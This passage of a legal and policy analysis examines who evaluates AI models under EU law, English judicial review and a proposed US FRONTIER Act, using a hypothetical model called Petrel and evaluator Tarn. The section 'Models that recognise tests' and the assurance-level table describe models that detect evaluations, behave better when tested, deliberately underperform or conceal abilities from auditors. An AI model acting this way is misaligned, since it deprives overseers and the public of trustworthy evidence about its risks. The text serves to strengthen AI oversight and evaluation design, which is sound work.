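The EU also relies on private organisations to write technical rules. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* describes how, since 1985, EU product laws of this type have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The two main bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private, and industry experts do much of the drafting.

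#### James Elliott

For decades it was unclear whether these standards were law. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the European Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" and that the Court could interpret it. The builder, James Elliott, had sued its supplier of crushed rock, blaming the rock for cracks in the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre. The supply contract required rock that met the Irish version of the standard.

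The judges acknowledged that a private organisation had written the standard. But the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" the work. It set the scope in a detailed mandate, approved the work programme, received annual reports and checked the final drafts. The standard also had no legal effect until the Commission published the reference. The judges did not test this arrangement against *Meroni*, although a committee that decides how much sulphur is safe in building stone has more discretion than a company estimating a levy.

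Under the ruling, the presumption lets a product circulate freely in the EU but does not settle whether the seller kept a contract. The Irish court could also accept evidence from tests that the standard did not mention. By the same reasoning, a developer that follows a harmonised AI standard could sell its system across the EU and still lose a contract claim from a customer who had paid for a better system.

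Some lawyers read the case narrowly. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the words "part of Union law" relate only to the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend in March 2024.

#### Public access

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The Court's Grand Chamber held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. It relied on *James Elliott* and on the rule of law, under which people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the judgment left their copyright intact. Members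 of the public can therefore ask the Commission for a harmonised standard, but receiving a copy does not give them the right to republish it.

An earlier case concerned an EU tobacco law that required laboratories to measure cigarette emissions by methods that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) kept behind a paywall. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that these methods left tiny ventilation holes in the filter open, although smokers cover them with their fingers and lips. In 2022 the Court upheld the law but ruled that the ISO methods could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them in the *Official Journal*.

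Publishing tests in full creates a problem for AI that it does not create for toys or cigarettes, because a developer can train a model on the published questions until it passes, even if it would fail new ones. A harmonised AI standard would therefore do better to publish the method, including how to score half-refusals, and leave the questions to the evaluator. This leaves the evaluator with some of the discretion that *Meroni* restricts.

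### Who judges an AI system under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves. Where it requires an outside assessment, a notified body carries it out. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private, that member states designate to check products against EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

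| Type of AI | Who judges it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The developer, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
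| Safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| General-purpose models, such as Petrel | The developer; the Commission may evaluate the model itself | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

No outside body has to check credit-scoring or recruitment systems before they go on sale, even though both can ruin someone's prospects. If a biometric system is intended for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

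The rule in the first row gives standards bodies more influence than they appear to have. A developer of emotion-recognition software must hire a notified body as long as no harmonised standard exists. Once the Commission publishes references to suitable standards, the developer can follow them and assess itself. The standards therefore determine both how safe the product must be and whether an outsider must check it. Manufacturers of regulated products have a similar option if their product law allows self-assessment, but the Omnibus requires them to apply standards that cover *all* the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

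The Omnibus also took machinery out of this arrangement. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

#### How a notified body gets and loses its status

If Tarn wants to assess cameras marketed as able to read emotions, it applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. That authority checks Tarn's independence from developers and their competitors, its staff, its procedures and its insurance. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if Tarn has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole Act as it now stands.

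A designation covers only the types of AI that it names. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these types, including emotion recognition, image and video processing, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. If Tarn's designation covered only emotion recognition and image and video processing, Tarn could not assess a chatbot. A regulator can therefore narrow a firm's discretion by licensing it only for the work it does well.

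Bodies that already check medical devices or lifts may assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital to the Omnibus, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end six months before the duties for such products begin. If bodies have not been designated by then, manufacturers may be short of assessors when demand peaks.

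A notified body can be challenged on its competence or on a particular decision. If there is reason to doubt its competence, the Commission must investigate and can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the designation. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw it. A developer that disagrees with a particular decision can appeal. The Act requires an appeal procedure but doesn't specify who hears the appeal. The breast-implant litigation against a German notified body concerned its liability to patients instead.

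A refused developer also has an argument under EU trade law. In *Fra.bo* (2012), an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings lost its certificate from a private German association after the association introduced a test that kept the rubber seal in boiling water for 3,000 hours. German law presumed that certified fittings were safe, and hardly anyone would buy uncertified ones. The Court held that the association had to respect the free movement of goods because it effectively controlled access to the market. Osier could use the case against a private evaluator in one member state if the evaluator's certificate effectively controlled market access for models from another.

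#### Notified bodies that act for the Commission

*Meroni* concerns powers that EU institutions delegate, so it does not obviously apply to the ordinary work of notified bodies, which member states designate. The Omnibus created an exception. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exclusions, systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body that acts "on behalf of the Commission". The developer pays the notified body directly.

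This arrangement easily passes the first *Meroni* test, because the delegation is express. It should also pass the second, since the Act gives the AI Office the task that the notified body performs. On the third, the fact that the notified body acts in the Commission's name suggests that a developer could hold the Commission to its usual duties to give reasons and submit to review, although the text leaves the route to court unclear. The result on the fourth depends on the standards. If they define acceptable accuracy for a face-recognition system, the notified body measures and reports, but if they tell it only to check that accuracy is "appropriate", it makes the policy choice.

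The Commission can withdraw the delegation with immediate effect if a notified body does its work badly. Withdrawal protects future developers but does not correct certificates already issued. Adding a sentence that lets the AI Office replace any individual finding would make the scheme much safer, for the reason the Court gave in the Banco Popular case.

### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

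Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as Petrel, must evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval from a notified body or anyone else to release them.

The Commission can evaluate the model if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 92 of the Act lets it appoint experts to do this on its behalf, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

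The experts examine and report, but only the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and it must hear the developer first. Of all the arrangements in the Act, this one complies most clearly with *Meroni*. It resembles the referral in the FRONTIER Act, except that here the public authority picks the evaluator. The Omnibus gave the AI Office a similar power to appoint outside experts and auditors for the finished systems it supervises.

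#### The Code of Practice

Most routine outside testing will happen under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside testing only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

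The developer chooses the evaluator, judges whether it is qualified and makes the final decision on release. *Meroni* therefore does not apply, because no EU institution has delegated anything. The second exception may give a developer an incentive to find no evaluator qualified, though the Commission could ask to see the applications the developer rejected.

Following the Code helps a developer show that it complies, but the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. An evaluation under the Code is therefore evidence of compliance, with less legal force than a harmonised standard and far less than a certificate required for release.

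### Datafin and the private body with public work

English courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for giving a private company too much power, but they can review how the company uses that power. Since 1986, they have sometimes reviewed a company's use of power even when that power did not come from statute.

The case arose from a takeover contest for McCorquodale, a printing company. Datafin offered 315 pence a share. The Kuwait Investment Office then bought about 2.4 million shares at 315.5 pence and pledged them to the rival bidder, Norton Opax. The Office would earn about £350,000 in underwriting fees if Norton Opax's bid succeeded and £35,000 if it failed. Datafin complained to the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers that the Office and Norton Opax were secretly acting together, in breach of the Panel's code. The Panel found no agreement to act together.

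In the Court of Appeal case *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with Datafin. Sir John Donaldson held that courts could still review it, rejecting its lawyer's argument that they could review only bodies whose power came from legislation or the Crown. He said there must be a "public element, which can take many different forms", and the body must not derive its power solely from the consent of the people it regulates. The Panel had that element because the government had chosen to rely on it instead of writing detailed rules of its own. The Stock Exchange could expel a member for breaching the Panel's code or refuse to list a company's shares.

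The Panel's lawyer also said that if the Panel behaved unfairly, it would lose the City's support or Parliament would step in. Donaldson asked how long that would take and who would help the victims in the meantime. The same questions apply to AI evaluators who point to their reputation as a safeguard.

The judges accepted Datafin's argument on jurisdiction but ruled against it because they found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. Donaldson also wanted courts to avoid intervening in live takeovers. The Panel's decisions would stand until a court set them aside, and judges would normally rule later, for future guidance, so that bidders could not use lawsuits as a tactic. This approach suits a market in which thousands of people have already traded shares. It would work badly for Osier, because a declaration next year that Tarn had been unfair would not recover a year of lost sales. It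 would be even worse for the public if Tarn had wrongly passed a dangerous model.

#### Applying the test to an AI evaluator

Later judges have described the test as a search for a "sufficient public element, flavour or character". Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* quotes the court's concession that this was very broad, "not to say question-begging". The precedents are more useful than this wording. In 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's decision to disqualify the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa from the 1989 Oaks after a positive drug test. The Club controlled British racing, but the government had not made it part of any public system, and owners had agreed to its rules.

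Four versions of Tarn's role would probably produce these results:

- If Marlow hires Tarn voluntarily, Tarn's power comes from a contract and no court will review its report, though Marlow could sue over a breach.
- If an Act requires Tarn's certificate before release, Osier can almost certainly seek review.
- If ministers announce that they will not legislate because Tarn's testing is adequate, and regulators penalise developers that Tarn fails, the case is very close to *Datafin*.
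- If insurers alone insist on Tarn's approval, Tarn may be as powerful as the Jockey Club and just as far beyond review.

On review, the judge would consider whether Tarn followed the law and its own published method, acted fairly and reached a decision that a reasonable evaluator could reach. The judge would not rescore Petrel. A claimant needs the court's permission and must apply promptly and normally within three months.

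A minister who wants to hand over an existing statutory power needs legal authority to delegate it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the court overturned dockers' suspensions because the board responsible for discipline had left the decision to a port manager. The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers authorise contractors to perform many ministerial functions, and the law treats the contractor's acts as the minister's own. The Act generally excludes powers to make regulations, enter or search premises, or interfere with personal liberty. A minister could therefore use it to have Tarn process applications, but would need a new Act to let a private committee write binding thresholds or to let Tarn search Marlow's offices.

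### Must the evaluator lack discretion, or only be supervised?

Tarn's decision to count Petrel's 12 half-refusals as refusals, after holding similar ones against Osier, would fare differently in the three traditions.

Under US federal law, Tarn may choose how to count such answers if the agency can reverse the choice before it takes effect. Under *Meroni*, the public authority should have set the rule for counting them, or at least given criteria precise enough for a court to check Tarn's count. In England, Parliament may leave the choice to Tarn. Donaldson accepted that the Panel needed an "enormously wide discretion" to work well. Osier's remedy would be to challenge Tarn in court for treating two developers differently, and Tarn would lose if it could not justify the difference.

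The EU does not apply its strict rule consistently. Private committees make real policy choices when they write harmonised standards, but the Court accepted these standards in *James Elliott* because the Commission supervised the process. For standards, EU law is closer to the American approach than *Meroni* suggests. The two still differ on decisions about individual companies. Routine approval can satisfy the American private nondelegation doctrine, whereas the High Authority lost in *Meroni* because it adopted figures it could not improve on.

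US state law falls between the two because the Texas and California tests depend on both how wide the discretion is and who can correct its use.

A developer of an international scheme should design it to satisfy *Meroni*, since a design that does will usually satisfy the others. The authority would adopt the rule for scoring half-refusals, Tarn would apply it and explain its count, and the authority could recount before anyone lost a sale. The main drawback is delay, because whenever models start giving a new kind of half-answer, the authority has to decide how to count it before Tarn can finish its score.

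## Writing the evaluator's mandate: question, criteria and access

An evaluator's mandate is the text in a statute, licence or contract that sets the question the evaluator must answer, the criteria for answering it and the access the developer must give. The evaluator decides whatever the mandate leaves open, so an agency that wants to decide how evaluators count a model's partial refusals, for example, has to put the rule in the mandate.

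We can gauge how much that is by imagining two competent, honest evaluators who receive the same mandate and the same model and cannot confer. If they could return opposite verdicts, the mandate has delegated the choice between those verdicts. The mandate in the Petrel story fails even an easier version of this test, because one evaluator, Tarn, counted the same kind of answer in Marlow's favour and against Osier.

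### Five judgment calls in one evaluation

Petrel passed because Tarn recorded refusals to 384 of 400 dangerous questions, or 96 percent, and the pass mark was 95 percent. That result depended on at least five choices, and legislators made none of them.

The threat model describes who might misuse the system, with what skills and resources, and for what purpose. Petrel's statute refers to helping "a non-expert", which could mean a teenager with little time or a well-funded group that lacks only a biologist. The threat model also defines what counts as help. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers assistance with a weapon only if it "is not publicly available", and excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form. Under that definition, Petrel's 12 half-refusals, which name a textbook chapter, would probably not count as dangerous. If the test were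 whether the model saved a novice months of searching, they might be among the most dangerous answers in the set.

Then someone has to choose the questions. Suppose half of the 400 are blunt requests for a weapon, half look like ordinary research, and all 16 of Petrel's failures came from the research half. Petrel refused 92 percent of the requests in that half. It would probably have failed if a committee had chosen only research-style questions, and would have received a perfect score if the committee had chosen only blunt requests.

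Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Tarn asked each question once, but someone trying to build a weapon would rephrase it and try again. If Petrel had a 96 percent chance of refusing each attempt, independently of earlier ones, a user who tried ten times would get an answer about one time in three (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). Real attempts are not independent, because Petrel would refuse some questions every time and a skilled attacker would learn from each refusal. Besides rewording questions, testers can examine a version of the model without its guardrails, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as necessary for estimating the worst case.

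The 95 percent threshold allows 20 dangerous answers, although one might be enough to cause harm. It also makes no allowance for sampling error. If the 400 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a measured score of 96 percent is consistent with a true refusal rate between about 94 and 98 percent. Petrel's true rate may therefore be below the threshold, and the mandate should specify whether the developer or the public bears that uncertainty.

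Finally, someone has to infer from the test how the model will behave in use. Tarn tested Petrel in a plain chat window, whereas Marlow's customers use it with web search, memory and Gatewell's filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial view like this as enough to judge the overall risk. It describes four forms, which might affect Petrel as follows:

- Marlow supplies a drug company with a version that refuses less, and Tarn never sees it.
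- After the test, Marlow relaxes the filter or adds a tool.
- Petrel refuses a dangerous request in a chat but completes it piece by piece when other software chains many small tasks together.
- Marlow protects its public service well and its stored model badly, so a thief can run Petrel without any filter.

### A narrow question and a broad one

The FRONTIER Act gives its evaluators two very different questions to answer. In the yearly audit, they assess whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own published framework. If Marlow promised an outside biology test before every release and skipped one, any two auditors with the release records would agree that it had skipped the test. They might disagree about whether one omission is a "material" deviation, but that disagreement is small and easy for an outsider to follow.

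In its continuing assessment, an IVO judges whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model passes if B > p × H, where B is the value of the benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose an evaluator values Petrel's medical benefits at $3 billion and the harm from an engineered outbreak at $100 billion. Petrel then passes if its chance of causing such an outbreak is below 3 percent. An evaluator who agreed on the harm but valued the benefits at $500 million would set the limit at 0.5 percent. Neither evaluator can tell from a refusal score of 96 percent whether the actual chance is 0.1 percent or 5 percent.

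The benchmark has two other odd consequences. It allows a more beneficial model to carry more risk, even if the people exposed to the risk are not the ones who benefit. It also allows a developer to leave out a cheap safeguard. If Petrel's expected benefit is $3 billion and its expected harm is $1 billion, it passes without a $10 million filter that would halve the harm. A mandate could prevent such omissions by also requiring the evaluator to assess whether any further safeguard would be worth its cost.

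Still, only the broad question catches a developer that keeps every promise but promises little. The bill partly closes this gap in the narrow audit by requiring the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. If those requirements are decent, the narrow audit becomes much more useful.

The bill is weaker on how to weigh benefits against risk. Because IVOs propose their own methods, two IVOs could assign different values to a life saved or a death risked. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to impose a common method. A court might not accept that, because the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

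It would be better for the evaluator to estimate the probability and size of the harm, with a range for each, and leave the weighing to a public official. Estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic still takes a great deal of judgment, but officials and courts could then see which part of the verdict came from evidence and which from a view about acceptable risk. An EU institution would probably have to divide the work this way anyway, because *Meroni* limits the discretion it can delegate.

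### Rewriting a vague mandate

Many drafters would begin with a sentence like this: "The evaluator shall certify that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of assisting in the creation of biological weapons." It leaves all five judgment calls to Tarn. A precise version for Petrel might read:

1. The evaluator shall test the version of Petrel that Marlow intends to sell, with the same tools and filters, and shall repeat the test with the filters off.
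2. The evaluator shall assume a user who has no training in biology beyond school, ordinary internet access and three months to spend.
3. The agency shall draw 400 dangerous and 600 harmless questions at random from a sealed bank and release them to the evaluator on the day of the test.
4. The evaluator shall put each dangerous question in up to ten different wordings and keep a record of every attempt.
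5. The evaluator shall count a dangerous question as answered if any attempt produces the missing step or names a source that contains it. If an answer fits neither this rule nor a plain refusal, the agency shall rule on it within five working days and publish the ruling.
6. The evaluator shall report both sets of scores. The agency shall decide on release, and shall normally require at least 390 refusals of dangerous questions and no more than 30 of harmless ones, with the filters on.
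7. The finding shall lapse after six months, or earlier if Marlow changes the model, its tools or its filters.

Petrel would fail, because its score is 372 once the half-refusals count as answers, even before Tarn tries a second wording. The same rule would apply to Osier's model. The pass mark of 390 allows for chance, because a model that reaches it on a random sample very probably refuses at least 95 percent of the whole bank.

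Tarn would still use its skill to reword the questions, and a lazy tester would give Marlow a better score than a good one would. The record of attempts lets someone else check Tarn's effort. The sealed bank makes it harder for Marlow to train Petrel on the questions, but Tarn's staff will have seen 400 of them, so the agency will have to keep writing new ones.

A rule written precisely for chat answers may not cover the danger when models start ordering supplies or running laboratory equipment. The drafters could add an eighth clause requiring Tarn to report any serious danger it notices outside the test. Such a report should lead the agency to investigate but should not change the score.

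### Who writes private criteria, and what goes wrong

Most agencies would need help writing those clauses and would probably turn to a standards body. Two US Supreme Court cases show how competitors can exploit such a body, by interpreting its criteria or by voting on them.

#### Hydrolevel and the unofficial reply

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, writes engineering codes. The codes are advisory, but many federal regulations and state and local laws incorporate them. Volunteers from industry and government also answer the public's questions about what the codes mean, as *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability* explains.

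Hydrolevel sold a safety device for boilers and won a customer from a competitor, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, and the company then wrote to the Society asking whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's met the code. The Society referred the letter to the same chairman, who drafted an "unofficial response" that in effect called Hydrolevel's product unsafe. The Society sent the response on its own stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers. Hydrolevel asked for a correction, but the market continued to resist its product even after the committee had replied.

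In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the Society liable under antitrust law by six votes to three, although its volunteers had not acted for its benefit. The majority reasoned that if the Society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to supervise its volunteers as little as possible.

An interpretation of the code harmed Hydrolevel without any change to the code's text. An AI standards committee could harm Osier in the same way if a Marlow engineer on the committee arranged a private letter stating that a refusal followed by a reference does not comply. The fifth clause of the rewritten mandate guards against this by having the agency make and publish the ruling. A standards body that keeps the power to interpret its standard should at least exclude from the ruling any members who work for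 the company that asked the question or for one of its competitors.

#### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

In the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), steel companies had recruited 230 new members to a standards association to keep plastic conduit out of its National Electrical Code. The largest producer of steel conduit alone gathered 155 of them, according to the oral argument. The association's own safeguards failed. One of its professional panels had already approved plastic conduit, but a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting could still reject the proposal, whether or not they knew anything about wiring. The plastic manufacturer then appealed to the association's board and lost.

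The steel companies could say that they had complied with the letter of the rules. The majority in the US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) answered that private standard-setting can be expected to help competition only if safeguards stop members with an economic interest from biasing the process. An agency choosing a standards body should therefore ask who may vote, how recently they joined and who paid their fees, rather than rely only on a list of respectable member organisations.

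#### Europe's AI committee

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up, develops the European standards for AI. Its standards are for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models like Petrel. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the committee. According to the group's figures, reported by Euronews (2025), 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 percent. Almost a quarter of these came from US companies, with four members each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society had 9 percent of the members.

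The figures come from a critic and are nearly two years old. The committee's meetings have since grown, and about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). National standards bodies, not individual experts, approve the final text, so holding most of the committee's seats does not give a group most of the votes. That makes the committee much harder to pack than the electrical association's annual meeting. The drafters still have great influence, since they choose what the national bodies vote on.

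Outsiders find that influence hard to trace. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Commission that the committee published no minutes or list of participants and bound its members to confidentiality. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answered that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting, and that CEN and CENELEC remind participants of their mandatory code of conduct at each meeting. Outsiders cannot learn from a code of conduct who proposed a particular threshold. After a further complaint from the group, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency in this work.

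The committee has also been slow. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). They were due by August 2025, but in April 2025 Kroet (2025) reported that the work would probably run into 2026 (*EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The first finished standard, on quality management, is dated 12 July 2026, more than three years after the request (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Another, on taxonomy, was still open for public comment in July 2026 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

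To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation, called the Enquiry, had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure "exceptional and temporary" and says that comments from the Enquiry would go into the next version. A scoring rule could therefore be published with a flaw that a consumer group had pointed out during the Enquiry. Danish Standards noted that the quality-management standard did go through a formal vote.

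Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Shaw argue that the European Commission, rather than standards bodies, should preside over standards that attract significant political disagreement, in the form of "common specifications" (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). This is a sensible division for AI safety. A private committee can decide how to format a test log, while a public authority decides how many dangerous answers are too many. The authority would need enough technical staff to set that limit, and governments delegated in the first place because they lacked such staff.

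### Using a single number instead

A measure that any laboratory could calculate would reduce the need for committees. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. A law could require stronger safeguards for any model that scored below a set figure.

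Two evaluators who cannot confer should get the same perplexity figure if they use the same model and the same text. But choosing the text requires judgment, because a model may predict computer code much better than biology papers.

A developer close to the threshold could also game the measure by training its model to predict the chosen text badly while leaving its other abilities intact.

Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure safety. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how often they refuse dangerous questions. At most, perplexity could serve as a trigger for closer evaluation, much as laws now use 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models they cover. Developers could also game a trigger, so a statute should not make perplexity the only one.

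### Access and the confidence it supports

A precise question is of little use if the evaluator lacks the access needed to answer it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link an auditor's access to the conclusions the auditor can support. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model.

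| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Testing found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
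| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable; incident records; staff interviews | The developer's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box; authority to examine any system or decision | No hidden training run above an agreed size took place | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
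| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal treats AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year and AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027, with prompt investment. AAL-4 appeared infeasible. If a statute passed now required assurance against deliberate deception, nobody could yet provide it.

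Cost is a weak reason for stopping at AAL-1. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has revenue above $5 billion over three years, and a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.02% of that. A shortage of qualified auditors and fear of leaks are more serious obstacles.

Tarn tested Petrel through a chat window, which is AAL-1 at best. Tarn's certificate nevertheless supports a release under a statute that forbids materially helping a non-expert to make a weapon. Ruling out such help would require searching for abilities that simple questioning does not reveal. A drafter can prevent this mismatch by first deciding what the certificate must establish, then writing the necessary access into the mandate.

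#### What the FRONTIER Act would open

The bill does not specify an AAL. An IVO would be entitled to access unredacted materials, records, systems and staff as far as "reasonably necessary", including for models the developer uses only internally. That access could be as broad as under AAL-3, although AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay. Any security restrictions on the IVO would have to be narrowly tailored.

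The yearly auditor would have a weaker position, because the developer could forbid note-taking and copying and make the auditor read everything on the developer's premises. Developers have good reason to worry about theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But an auditor without notes cannot easily compare what two managers said or defend a finding months later.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests monitored laptops, on-site work and secure computing environments where neither side can take the other's secrets. These environments can also stop the developer from watching the tests and preparing its next model for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried one such environment, though only on small models not in commercial use.

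#### When the developer refuses access

Under the bill, an IVO's report must describe any material limit on the IVO's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds something without adequate justification. For example, if Marlow refused without good reason to show Tarn the version of Petrel it built for the drug company, Tarn would treat that version as unsafe until Marlow produced it. Financial auditors already have standards for similar situations.

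The mandate should include this rule because an evaluator hoping for repeat business will find it hard to impose the rule itself. The mandate also needs a quick way to settle disputes, since evaluators can ask for more than they need.

### Models that recognise tests

Even with more access, an evaluator may be misled by a model that recognises a test and behaves better in it than it would in use, or hides an ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects deliberate underperformance to become more likely as systems grow more capable, and recommends that auditors look for it from AAL-2 upwards. An evaluator also cannot assume that a model has not noticed a test just because it doesn't mention it.

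The possibility that a model recognises tests casts much more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If Petrel gives Tarn a working recipe for a pathogen, Tarn knows that Petrel can produce one. If Petrel refuses 400 questions, Tarn has learned only how it responds to questions that may look like a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and, where privacy rules allow, compare the results with records of ordinary use. Both steps reduce the difference between test results and behaviour in use, but if a model recognised even some of the tests, its average result would still look better than its behaviour in use.

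A certificate should therefore state what the evaluator did to check whether the model recognised the test, and what the evaluator found. The agency can then decide how much weight to give a good score. For a model with a proven dangerous ability, relying on controls that work even if the model misbehaves would be safer than relying on its record of refusing.

### What an evaluator should refuse to certify

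The limits of testing and access mean that an honest evaluator will sometimes have to turn down the wording a client or agency wants. It should refuse to certify:

- that a model "is safe", without naming the version, the setting and the threat
- that a model lacks a dangerous ability, when the tests were short or the evaluator had only black-box access
- that a model will behave in use as it did in the test, if the evaluator cannot rule out that the model recognised the test
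- that benefits outweigh risks, unless the mandate supplies a method for weighing them
- that a company manages its risks well, on the evidence of one product
- any claim that depends on records the developer withheld.

Agencies, insurers and customers will say they need a yes or a no, and it should come from whoever has authority to accept the remaining risk. Otherwise the evaluator takes on that authority by wording a conclusion confidently. IVOs have a further reason for care under the FRONTIER Act, because the lead assessor must sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits no material information.

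Tarn could truthfully have certified that the version of Petrel it tested gave no direct answer to 384 of 400 dangerous questions in one round of black-box testing. It would have had to add that 12 of those replies named a source containing the answer, that it tried only one wording of each question, and that it did not check whether Petrel detected that it was being tested. Marlow would have found that certificate much less useful for advertising, but an official could have used it to decide whether to allow the release.

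## Deciding who appoints, pays and removes the evaluator

As long as Marlow can choose its evaluator, it can take its next model to a firm that writes more flattering certificates. Tarn's staff know this when they draft their report, even if nobody at Marlow mentions it.

### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

Fees are the most familiar source of influence, but there are at least six others. Replacing Marlow's payments with a fixed fee from a public fund would remove few of them.

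| Source of influence | How it could affect Tarn's judgment of Petrel | Would a fixed fee from a public fund remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Marlow could pay more for a pass, or pay late after a fail | Yes |
| Repeat business | Tarn wants next year's contract | Only if Marlow also loses the choice of evaluator |
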